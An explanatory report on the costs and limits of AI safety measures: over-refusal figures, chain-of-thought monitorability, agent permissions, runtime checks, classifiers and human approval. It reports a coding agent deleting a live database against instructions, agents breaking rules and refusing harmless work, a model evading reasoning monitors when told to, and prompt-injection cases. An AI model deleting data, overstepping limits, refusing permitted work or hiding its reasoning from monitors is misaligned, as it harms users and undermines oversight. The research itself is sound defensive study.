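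Training a model to reason can also make it less safe, as it did in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. Using reasoning that a model has already learned can have the same effect. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) switched Qwen3's reasoning on and off without changing any weights. Unsafe answers were more common with reasoning on at all four model sizes, rising, for example, from 31.7% to 40.8% in the model with 1.7 billion weights. The increase was statistically significant at the three smaller sizes and was less than two percentage points at eight billion weights.

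Most of the damage to unrelated skills therefore seems to come from which examples developers use, whose wording the examples are in, how many there are, and at what stage of training they are used. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reaches the compatible conclusion that developers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. There is little evidence for large models. Sun and colleagues applied their method to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 86.6 to 85.3. They don't report its mathematics or programming scores in that comparison.

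### Refusing harmless requests

Better training can't remove every tradeoff between safety and helpfulness, because harmful and harmless requests sometimes look the same. A question about which medicines are dangerous together could come from a worried parent or from a poisoner. If both use the same words and the model has no other information about them, it will either refuse some harmless requests or help with some harmful ones.

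Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and counting how many it refuses. Sun and colleagues averaged the results of three such tests. Their comparison includes several models that other researchers had trained for safety.

| | Harmless requests refused | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B before safety training | 4.7% | 51.7 |
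| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1 |
| *SAVeR²* without harmless look-alikes in training | 47.7% | 99.0 |
| *SAVeR²* with harmless look-alikes in training | 22.3% | 96.1 |

Without training on the look-alikes, *SAVeR²* refused almost half the harmless requests. Training on them cut that by more than half but lowered safety by about three points. Over-refusal also varied between tests, from 10% on one to 39% on another, so a single figure is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

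The version that refused 47.7% of harmless requests that look dangerous has safety scores matching the method's main results, so it appears to be the version that produced them. If so, the model that kept its general average almost intact also refused nearly half of these requests. Tests of mathematics and programming can't detect this problem, because their questions don't look dangerous.

How much over-refusal matters depends on who uses the model. Suppose a model refuses 22.3% of harmless requests that look harmful and no other harmless ones. If one in 100 of a shop's harmless requests looks harmful, the model will refuse about 0.2% of all the shop's harmless requests. At a computer-security firm where half the harmless requests look harmful, it will refuse about 11%. Each organisation should therefore test the model on its own requests.

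The mix of training examples affects this too. Zhao and colleagues varied the share of harmful requests in their earlier training stage. With only harmful requests, attack success fell to zero, but over-refusal rose sharply and general scores dropped. A mix with a quarter harmful requests gave the best overall balance.

Developers can also give the model more information than the request contains. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing on 3 September 2026, to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. If the flags are accurate, the model can be strict with a few users without refusing more requests from everyone else. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless ones, but it gives no figures for either claim.

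### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

A model's chain of thought is the text in which it works through a problem. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that writing out this text makes models more accurate and easier to interpret. Readability was therefore partly a by-product of better performance, whereas language models built to be interpretable usually perform worse.

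A person or another model can monitor an agent's chain of thought for signs that it is about to break a rule, and may spot them before it acts. This works only if the text reflects what the model is doing, and like any explanation, it may not.

Training can widen that gap. The method that Latif and colleagues use to restore safety shows how this could happen. When a model responds to a harmful request, a grader gives both the answer and the reasoning a mark from 1, for no harmful help, to 5, for complete harmful help. If a is the answer's mark and t is the reasoning's mark, the reward is

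0.75 × (5 − a)/4 + 0.25 × (5 − t)/4

A model that works out the harmful details and then refuses has a = 1 and t = 5, so it earns 0.75. With harmless reasoning, it would earn 1. It could earn the extra 0.25 by not working out the details, or by working them out in some form but leaving them out of the text. The grader sees only the text, so it can't tell which happened, and its mark is only a proxy for safe behaviour.

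A developer can avoid directly rewarding a model for making its reasoning look better by hiding the chain of thought from graders, so that they score only the answer and the actions. This protection is incomplete because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training on the answer may also change the reasoning.

Several of the methods that reduce the safety tax do the opposite. *SAVeR²* rewards reasoning that assesses whether a request is safe, and Jia and colleagues' reward also covers the reasoning. This makes sense because users of open models can usually read the reasoning, and a refusal does little good if the harmful details appear just above it. *SAVeR²* raised the seven-billion-weight model's score from 24.6 to 77.9 on a test of how safely models reason. Part of that improvement could be in what the model writes rather than in how it reaches its answer, and the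 test can't separate the two.

A developer that hides the reasoning from users can more easily leave it ungraded during training. But the developer then can't use grading to correct bad reasoning, and it has to pay for monitoring. OpenAI says it monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, at "significant compute cost". It doesn't say how much, so outsiders can't compare the cost with the harm that monitoring prevents.

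Requiring readable reasoning may also rule out more efficient designs. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers. These models pass their internal values through the same layers several times, so they can do more computation before writing each word. This computation produces no text for a monitor to read. If developers found that models reasoned better or more efficiently this way, keeping the reasoning in words would make models less capable or less efficient, which it has mostly not done so far.

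### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's documents for the September release say Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Gizmodo quotes the system card, the technical document that accompanied the model, as reporting a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". According to The Stack, the card says the decline holds across most output lengths.

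OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. The company says it has seen no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It also stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring, which is not how most people use it.

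In other respects, OpenAI reports that Astra behaves better. It was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, and it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks. The overview doesn't explain how much those flags depended on reading the chain of thought. If they partly did, some of the drop could reflect Astra's less revealing reasoning. Tests based only on a model's actions would be better evidence, because they don't rely on what it writes.

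OpenAI calls preserving readable reasoning a "core goal" of its research, and says the results show that it is important to develop ways to check models without relying on the chain of thought. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, had already co-written a 2025 paper that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

Several safety experts told Fortune they worried mainly that other companies would copy looped Transformers and extend the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. They did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. The case for a shared standard is strongest if readable reasoning proves expensive,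 because a developer that paid for it alone could lose customers to competitors that did not.

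## Limiting what an agent may do

A company that can't follow a model's reasoning can still limit what the model can do. It can withhold a password, cap a payment, or run software that reviews all the model's previous actions before allowing the next one. These limits work from outside the model, so they don't depend on its training or on whether it follows instructions. But they can stop work the company wanted done.

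### Instructions and enforced limits

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would keep the databases that agents use for development separate from live ones.

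Lemkin's instruction was part of the model's input, along with the rest of the task. It may have made the deletion less likely, but the agent still had the access needed to delete the data. If the agent had been working on a separate copy, or through an account without the right to delete, the same command would have left the live data intact. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) make the general point in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that an instruction lowers the chance of a violation but can't stop an action the agent has already chosen.

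Instructions can still prevent many forbidden actions. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Sonnet 5 faced simulated situations that invited forbidden actions. Without seeing the policy, it took a forbidden action in 98.5% of them. With the policy in its instructions, the share fell to 14.8%, but the agent also started refusing work in 8.8% of harmless cases. A separate model trained to check the agent's actions reduced violations to 8.2%.

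Some benchmarks count a task as completed only if the agent followed the rules. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) gave three web-browsing agents 375 tasks in business software. The tasks came with 3,057 rules, such as asking the user before deleting a customer's record. The agents finished 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule. The share finished without breaking a rule fell from 18.2% for tasks with one rule to 7.1% for tasks with five or more.

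Agents have improved greatly since then, but the gap remains. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, agents succeeded on 66.8% of tasks with explicit prohibitions and 82.1% of ordinary tasks. All 16 model runs did worse on the tasks with prohibitions, by 8.8 to 20.0 percentage points. The two groups contain different tasks, so part of the gap may reflect differences in difficulty.

Anyone who looks only at task success can miss a decline in rule-following. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) reports that when testers put agents under pressure, high task success often came with a sharp fall in compliance.

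The scores only record violations after they happen, so these gaps don't show how much enforcing the rules would lower the completion rate. Suppose software had blocked every violation, and nothing else, in the test by Levy and colleagues. The completion rate would have fallen from 24.3% to 15.0% if every blocked agent had given up, but it would have stayed at 24.3% if they had all found an acceptable way to finish. The effect of a limit on completion therefore depends on what agents do when they are blocked.

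### Read-only access, sandboxes and permissions

The simplest limit is to give an agent read-only access. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues let its agent investigate faults and write bug reports, but left any changes to the live system to engineers. This prevents the agent from deleting a database, but also from restarting a crashed service while the engineers are asleep.

A sandbox lets an agent make changes only in an isolated copy of a computer or database. Some of the teams automatically checked an agent's work in a sandbox before applying it to the live system. A sandbox can also block legitimate work. For example, if it has no internet connection, the agent can't download a file that the task requires.

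Tool permissions specify which tools an agent may use. One team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it. Kaptein and colleagues point out that permissions usually don't depend on what the agent has already done. For example, an agent that may read customer records and send emails can send those records to a stranger. Removing its email access would prevent that but also stop it from sending receipts.

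*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a publicly available system for managing these permissions. The system can require a user to confirm an action before it runs. The paper compares the system's features with those of other systems, but not their performance, so it doesn't show how much the limits hinder an agent.

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much restrictions hold back coding agents. They gave 12 models 89 command-line tasks at three levels of restriction, with three attempts at each. At the first level, the agent had full control of its computer. The second level removed its administrator rights. The third also limited it to approved internet addresses and let it write only to a few folders.

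At the strictest level, every model's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose, by 16% to 167%. The table shows the models with the smallest and largest cost increases, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and xAI's Grok 4.5. The costs are for one attempt at all 89 tasks.

| | Luna, success | Luna, cost | Grok, success | Grok, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | 71.9% | $13.28 | 82.0% | $46.20 |
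| No administrator rights | 56.6% | $14.25 | 73.0% | $81.59 |
| Strictest level | 53.9% | $15.41 | 74.9% | $123.49 |

For both models, most or all of the drop in success came from losing administrator rights. The further restrictions on files and the internet made little difference to success but raised Grok's costs considerably. A company could therefore learn more by testing restrictions one at a time than by comparing full control with the strictest settings.

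Part of the loss was unavoidable. Seven of the 89 tasks required something that the strictest level prohibited, so an agent that had always completed them would lose 7.9 points from these alone. Grok lost less than that in total. But Claude Sonnet 5 lost 18.3 points, and at least eight of those points came from tasks it could still have completed. This estimate allows for two tasks whose automatic scoring had rejected valid solutions. On one of them, the original scoring rejected all 36 attempts at the strictest level, while a corrected version accepted 81%.

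In most of the additional failures, the agent ran out of time or produced a wrong solution; agents seldom stopped early. The researchers had not told the agents about the restrictions, so each restriction appeared as an ordinary error message. Agents that knew their limits might waste less effort, but the experiment didn't test this. It also didn't measure what harm the restrictions would prevent, so it can't show whether they were worth the additional failures. With three attempts per task, small differences between models could be due to chance.

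### Fixed workflows in deployed agents

In a fixed workflow, the developer decides the order of the stages and the model does the work within each one. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that handles insurers' approvals for medical treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent can't skip the review, but it also can't add a stage for a case the developer didn't foresee.

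Pan and colleagues studied deployed agents between April and November 2025. They interviewed 20 teams, 14 with systems in full use and six running pilots. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents and focused on the 86 whose systems were in use or on trial. Respondents could skip questions, so some results rest on fewer answers.

Sixteen of the 20 teams limited their agents with structured workflows. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox with strict automatic testing. 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. The teams' reasons for limiting autonomy included reliability, complex problems, unpredictable planning and delays.

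Yet only 3% of respondents ranked governance as their top priority in development. Another 17% chose compliance, while 38% chose core technical performance, which includes reliability. Limiting an agent to ten steps is a form of governance, but these teams seem to have considered it ordinary engineering. Surveys about "governance" may therefore miss much of what organisations do to control their agents.

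By contrast, Kaptein and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the consulting and accounting firm KPMG, in which 75% of leaders at large companies named security, compliance and auditability among the most critical requirements for deploying agents. KPMG asked executives about requirements, while Pan and colleagues asked mostly technical staff about priorities, so the difference doesn't show that opinions changed within a year.

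The study by Pan and colleagues is good evidence that teams limit their agents, but it can't show that the limits made the agents succeed. It focused on agents that had already reached users, so it provides little evidence about restricted agents that failed, and it didn't compare the same agent with tighter and looser limits. In the wider survey, research prototypes took more steps than deployed agents. That may be because limits help agents reach users, or because teams add limits once customers depend on the system.

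Weak models could also explain the limits. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* that the best model of December 2025 failed about 40% of 150 simulated customer-support tasks. They think the ten-step limits reflect what agents of the time could not do. If so, teams will probably relax the limits as models improve. But if teams set the limits mainly so they can predict and check an agent's work, many will stay. Repeating the survey with the same teams and newer models would help distinguish between these explanations.

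### Rules checked before each action

Runtime checks are more flexible because the agent can propose any action, and software then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person to decide. The shop's $50 refund limit works this way.

Simple rules take almost no time to check. *AgentWall* (2026) reports an average of 0.2 milliseconds per decision, while the actions typically take tens or hundreds of milliseconds. In a short series of tests, the software made one mistake, refusing to delete a temporary folder when it should have asked the user. Checks that use a language model can be much slower. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Craft to Kernel*, found that existing checks added about 15 seconds and more than 10,000 tokens for each "skill", a packaged ability that a user can add to an agent.

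A fast rule can still give the wrong result if it lacks the relevant facts. Suppose an agent emails a contract to a colleague who left the project last week. The address looks normal and the document contains no forbidden words, so a check of the email alone would allow it. Blocking all emailed contracts would stop many acceptable messages.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a checker built for cases like this. The checker keeps a map of the organisation's people, files and other facts, and works out how a proposed action would change that map. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification. On 600 records of agents' work, it performed substantially better than a filter that looked only at content. An organisation using it would need to keep the map current, since an outdated entry could cause the checker to allow a forbidden action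 or block a permitted one.

Checks before each action can also help an agent finish its work. If an agent cancels the wrong booking, it may be unable to restore the booking, and the task fails. If a software check stops the cancellation, the agent can still find the right booking. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that such checks raised success on a benchmark that scores the final state of the data.

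The benefit also depends on whether the test rewards correct refusals. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark built on τ-bench, includes requests that the agent must refuse. A check that blocks one of these requests can raise the agent's score.

Robots need further checks after an action begins, because a movement that was safe at the start can become unsafe if a person steps in the way. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that checks actions beforehand and then monitors them. In 1,000 simulated trials, it stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions and detected 61.3% of the violations that arose during a movement. Other systems with checks beforehand were equally good at stopping unauthorised actions, but they detected none of the violations that arose during a movement.

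When conditions changed during a movement, the robot continued unsafely in 100% of cases without monitoring and in 22.2% with it. The researchers tested the system only in simulation, and a 22.2% rate would still be too high for many robots that work near people.

### Rules about the whole sequence of actions

A rule that stops an agent from emailing confidential records, without taking away its email, has to take account of several actions together.

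Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a system called FORGE to enforce such rules. It records each message, action and result, and links it to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Suppose the company wants to stop outsiders from tricking the agent into revealing secrets. It could use this rule:

block an action if it sends information outside, depends on untrusted material and depends on sensitive data

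The labels pass along the links. If the agent reads a supplier's document, FORGE marks the document as untrusted, and a summary of it gets the same label. If the agent then reads an internal price list and tries to email the supplier, FORGE blocks the email because it depends on both documents, and sends the agent the reason.

The rule can also block harmless emails, because a link means only that one thing *may* have influenced another. If the agent had read both documents but was emailing the supplier only to confirm a meeting, FORGE would still block the message. The company could add an exception for messages that a person has approved, though reviewing them would take some staff time.

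Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as email while attackers try to mislead them through the material the agents read. They compared it with information-flow control, an established method that labels data and restricts where it can go. FORGE was about as secure and let the agents complete substantially more tasks. The comparison is useful because both methods enforce limits, and it suggests that the more precise one interfered less with the agents' work. FORGE's guarantees still depend on the rules being right, because it will allow a harmful action if a rule permits it.

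Other systems that examine sequences have had trouble with false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which formal monitors caught most attacks but also raised an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, a company with 1,000 harmless tasks a day would get almost 300 false alarms daily.

Wen and colleagues tested a prototype called Arbiter-K, which also tracks where information came from. It stopped 76% to 95% of unsafe actions, while the built-in protections of the two agent frameworks they used stopped fewer than 9%. On one framework, it wrongly stopped fewer than 6% of harmless operations. If the rate were 6% and errors were independent, an agent would have a 46% chance of at least one wrong block in ten harmless operations.

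Wen and colleagues estimate that ending a session after a violation wastes at least 1,400 tokens per failed attempt. Arbiter-K is meant to return the reason for blocking an action so the agent can correct its approach and keep the work it has already done.

Some designs are still only proposals. Kaptein and colleagues suggest calculating the probability that an agent's next action will break a rule, given the agent's identity, its steps so far and the state of the organisation, but they offer no experiments. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, have written software that also looks for gradual changes in an agent's behaviour. The software is meant to catch series of payments that each look normal, like the ten $50 refunds in the earlier scenario, but they leave measurements of its performance for later work.

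In Marín and Chaudhary's design, each stage of checking can tighten the previous decision but never relax it. This makes it harder for an attacker to loosen the limits, but each stage can add mistaken blocks. If five independent stages each blocked 1% of harmless actions, they would block about 4.9% in total. Marín and Chaudhary also warn that adaptive checks can become unfair. A system with little data about a group may apply stricter limits to it, then treat the resulting blocks as evidence that the group is risky.

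### Separating instructions from data

Language models process user requests and documents as the same kind of text, so a document can influence which actions an agent takes. CaMeL, a system introduced in 2025, is designed to prevent this by dividing the work between two models.

1. One model sees the user's request but no untrusted documents. It writes a short program that lists the steps.
2. A second model reads the documents and extracts values that the program needs, such as an address. It can't use any tools.
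3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from and checks the company's rules before each action.

A document can therefore supply a wrong address, but it can't add a new step such as deleting a file. The rules can also prevent the agent from sending private data to an address from an untrusted source. The drawback is that some legitimate tasks depend on instructions in a document. If a user asks the agent to do everything on a colleague's to-do list, the first model can't plan the steps without seeing the list.

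CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. According to Davidovich and colleagues, it used 2.8 times as many tokens. Together, these figures imply about three times as many tokens per completed task. A company might accept the extra token use for an agent that can move money, but probably not for one that sorts newsletters.

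Davidovich and colleagues also cite results for other methods. Progent, a system that limits the tools an agent can use, largely preserved the agent's ability to complete tasks. But on the AgentDyn benchmark, some defences that rarely let attacks through also blocked a great deal of legitimate work.

### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a model that estimates whether text is harmful. It is useful when nobody can write an exact rule, as with a chemistry question that could be homework or part of a plan to make a weapon.

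Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects and used language models to generate examples of each. They used these to train one classifier to check users' requests and another to check the model's answers as it wrote them. The second classifier can stop an answer partway through. In automated tests, the model refused more than 95% of attempts to get around its safety training with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them.

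An early prototype had refused too many harmless requests. The improved version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on real traffic and needed 23.7% more computing. Sharma and colleagues thought these increases small enough to "maintain deployment viability". A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that the same increases had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Anthropic still deployed the classifiers with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to *Exstill* (2026).

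The successor is much cheaper. The table combines figures from Cunningham and colleagues and from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

| | First version | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Additional computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Harmless requests refused because of the classifiers | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Serious weaknesses found per million test queries | 18.7 | 5 |

Wrong refusals fell from about 3,800 to 500 per million harmless requests. The improvement in security is less certain, because testers found only one serious weakness in the successor, too few to estimate a rate precisely. All these figures come from Anthropic's own tests.

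Anthropic first replaced the two separate classifiers with one that checked a request and its answer together. This made the system harder to fool but used about 50% more computing. The researchers then reduced the amount of computing in two ways.

A small classifier looked at every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a larger one. Because the small classifier didn't refuse anything itself, it could be overcautious without annoying users. It used about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one, but because it ran on every exchange, it accounted for about 77% of the total. Together with other improvements, the two-stage design cut the system's compute use by a factor of 5.4.

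The researchers trained a simple linear model, called a probe, to detect harmful content from the internal values Claude already computes as it reads and writes. The probe averages its results over several tokens, so one odd word is less likely to cause an alarm. Using one probe for the first stage and combining another with the larger classifier in the second reduced the computation the system needed by a further factor of about eight.

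The drawbacks of a constraint can therefore change quickly even if its purpose stays the same. Someone who rejected classifiers in 2025 because they needed almost a quarter more computing would have to reconsider once they needed only 1% more. The drawbacks of CaMeL or the restrictions on coding agents could also shrink, though not necessarily by as much.

*Exstill* reports that OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide what a slower reasoning model should examine, and sometimes runs the slower model in parallel to reduce delay. Parallel checks work better for text that the company can tolerate showing briefly than for payments or deletions.

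The refusal rate is also low because Anthropic's classifiers mainly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and most people never ask about anything close to those subjects. A classifier for a more common subject, such as medical or financial advice, could have a much higher refusal rate across all users.

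## Adding human approval and explanations

When software can't determine whether to allow an action, it often refers the question to a person. In other systems, a person makes every decision and the AI only gives a recommendation, sometimes with an explanation. Both arrangements rely on the person to improve the result. Researchers have tested this many times and have often found no improvement.

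### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can correct a system's mistakes but can also spoil its good work. Let q be the share of outputs that the system gets right, a the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and b the share of its right outputs that she makes wrong. The accuracy after review is

q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a

Review therefore raises accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more outputs than she spoils, which means (1 − q)a must be greater than qb. If the system is right 95% of the time and the reviewer corrects half its mistakes, she must spoil less than about 2.6% of its right outputs. If the system improves to 99%, the limit falls to about 0.5%. As with the checker on the 50-step task, a reviewer who once raised accuracy can start to lower it as the system improves, even if she corrects and spoils outputs at the same rates as before.

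A reviewer can correct many mistakes and spoil few good outputs only if they know something the system doesn't, have time to use that knowledge, and can tell good outputs from bad. For example, an employee who remembers that the shop's courier lost a load of parcels last week could correct a wrongly refused refund, but probably not if she has five seconds for each request.

Users also differ in expertise. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the average user of its coding agent, Claude Code, is a developer who can read the commands that need approval. Claude Cowork is for general office work, and the company didn't expect Cowork's users to judge a command that finds and deletes every temporary file. So it put the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that at first could reach only the folders the user had chosen.

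It makes most sense for an agent to ask a person who has information or authority it lacks. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian give the example of a user who tells an agent to give Sarah a bonus, without saying which Sarah or how much. If the agent guesses, it makes the decision for the user. It should also ask before making a binding commitment that nobody has clearly approved. But if it only needs to know whether its last step worked, they recommend that it run one check itself and hand over to a person only if it still can't tell.

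### Explanations and the accuracy of decisions

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations help people make better decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these experiments was much better at the task than the participants. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were 51.1% accurate and the AI was 87.0% accurate. People who saw the AI's recommendations and explanations reached 74.6%, much better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

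Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Their participants decided whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, and some saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted text or a short written argument. Each condition had about 100 people, who earned a bonus for accuracy.

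On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, better than either the people or the AI alone. When they also saw an explanation, they were right 88% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. Explanations written by a person didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

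On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out in the averages. Accepting an AI's output when one should reject it is called over-reliance. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people found the AI's mistakes on that task easy to spot, so they may have learned to trust it less.

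The researchers also tried showing people an argument for each of the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less likely to agree with the AI automatically, but didn't make them significantly more accurate. They may have known to doubt the AI without knowing the right answer themselves.

### Comparing teams with the better of the two

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments to compare people working with AI to the better of the two working alone. On average, the combinations did worse, with a Hedges' g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the difference in average performance divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Combining the two improved performance when people were better than the AI and reduced it when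 the AI was better. By the formula above, this may be because a more accurate system leaves people fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers to wrongly change.

Most of those experiments predated generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, covers 420 papers on generative systems and finds a similar pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

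In this newer analysis, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone. This is consistent with the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. If the AI is better than the person, anything that makes the person accept more of its recommendations will raise their score, though accepting all of them would raise it further. Vaccaro and colleagues report no such association for improvement over the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Having the person and the AI do different parts of the work was associated with better results on both comparisons.

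These associations are exploratory, because experiments that used explanations or divided the work may also have differed in other ways. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied widely between experiments, so one can infer little about any particular job from the average.

Comparison with the better of the two is also a strict test. An organisation may not know in advance which is better, or the law may require a person to decide. An average score can also miss rare disasters, and preventing them may be the main reason for having a reviewer.

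### Approving what an agent does

An approval prompt may leave out the facts that make an action harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request shows an approved recipient and an ordinary file name, but not that the report contains the full invoices.

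The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 people. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
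| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The fullest prompt cut unsafe approvals by more than half compared with the short description, but it took twice as long and people found it more demanding. It is unclear whether the summary worked better than the log. After adjustment, the estimated reduction in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

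Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions, although half of the actions they saw were unsafe. Harmful actions are much rarer in ordinary work, so reviewers there would probably be less alert. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues let the software that traced where the data came from block actions itself. For one agent, this reduced the unsafe effects that went through from 43.3% to 5.0%. If software can detect that an action breaks a clear rule, blocking the action may be safer than explaining the problem to a person.

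Giving people a longer record to read doesn't necessarily help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants asked how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The last study tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with the display (g = −0.65 for time), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18), though such a small study could have missed a moderate improvement. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they were without the display (g = 0.85). They often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process had been reasonable.

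People could also set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action, and a second had a model review the actions for them. A third set rules for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

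The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but the share of unwanted actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than when people had to approve each action. People set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" instead of deciding in advance, so most of the decisions came back to them. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133.

### Approval fatigue

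People who see many approval prompts tend to pay less attention to each one, which is called approval fatigue. Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts in Anthropic's earlier data and 97% in the company's August 2026 figures. These rates don't prove that people were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were harmless. Hsu and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to insert a bad action and see who notices.

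Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of human approval with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, an approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. A classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

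Anthropic published this study to support its decision to make the classifier the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. In Yan's study, where each person saw at most 18 prompts, approving each action appears to have blocked slightly more than automated review did. People may therefore do better when they make few decisions and those decisions concern their own wishes.

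The classifier also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic says the classifier should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. There is much stronger evidence against routine approval clicks than against careful review.

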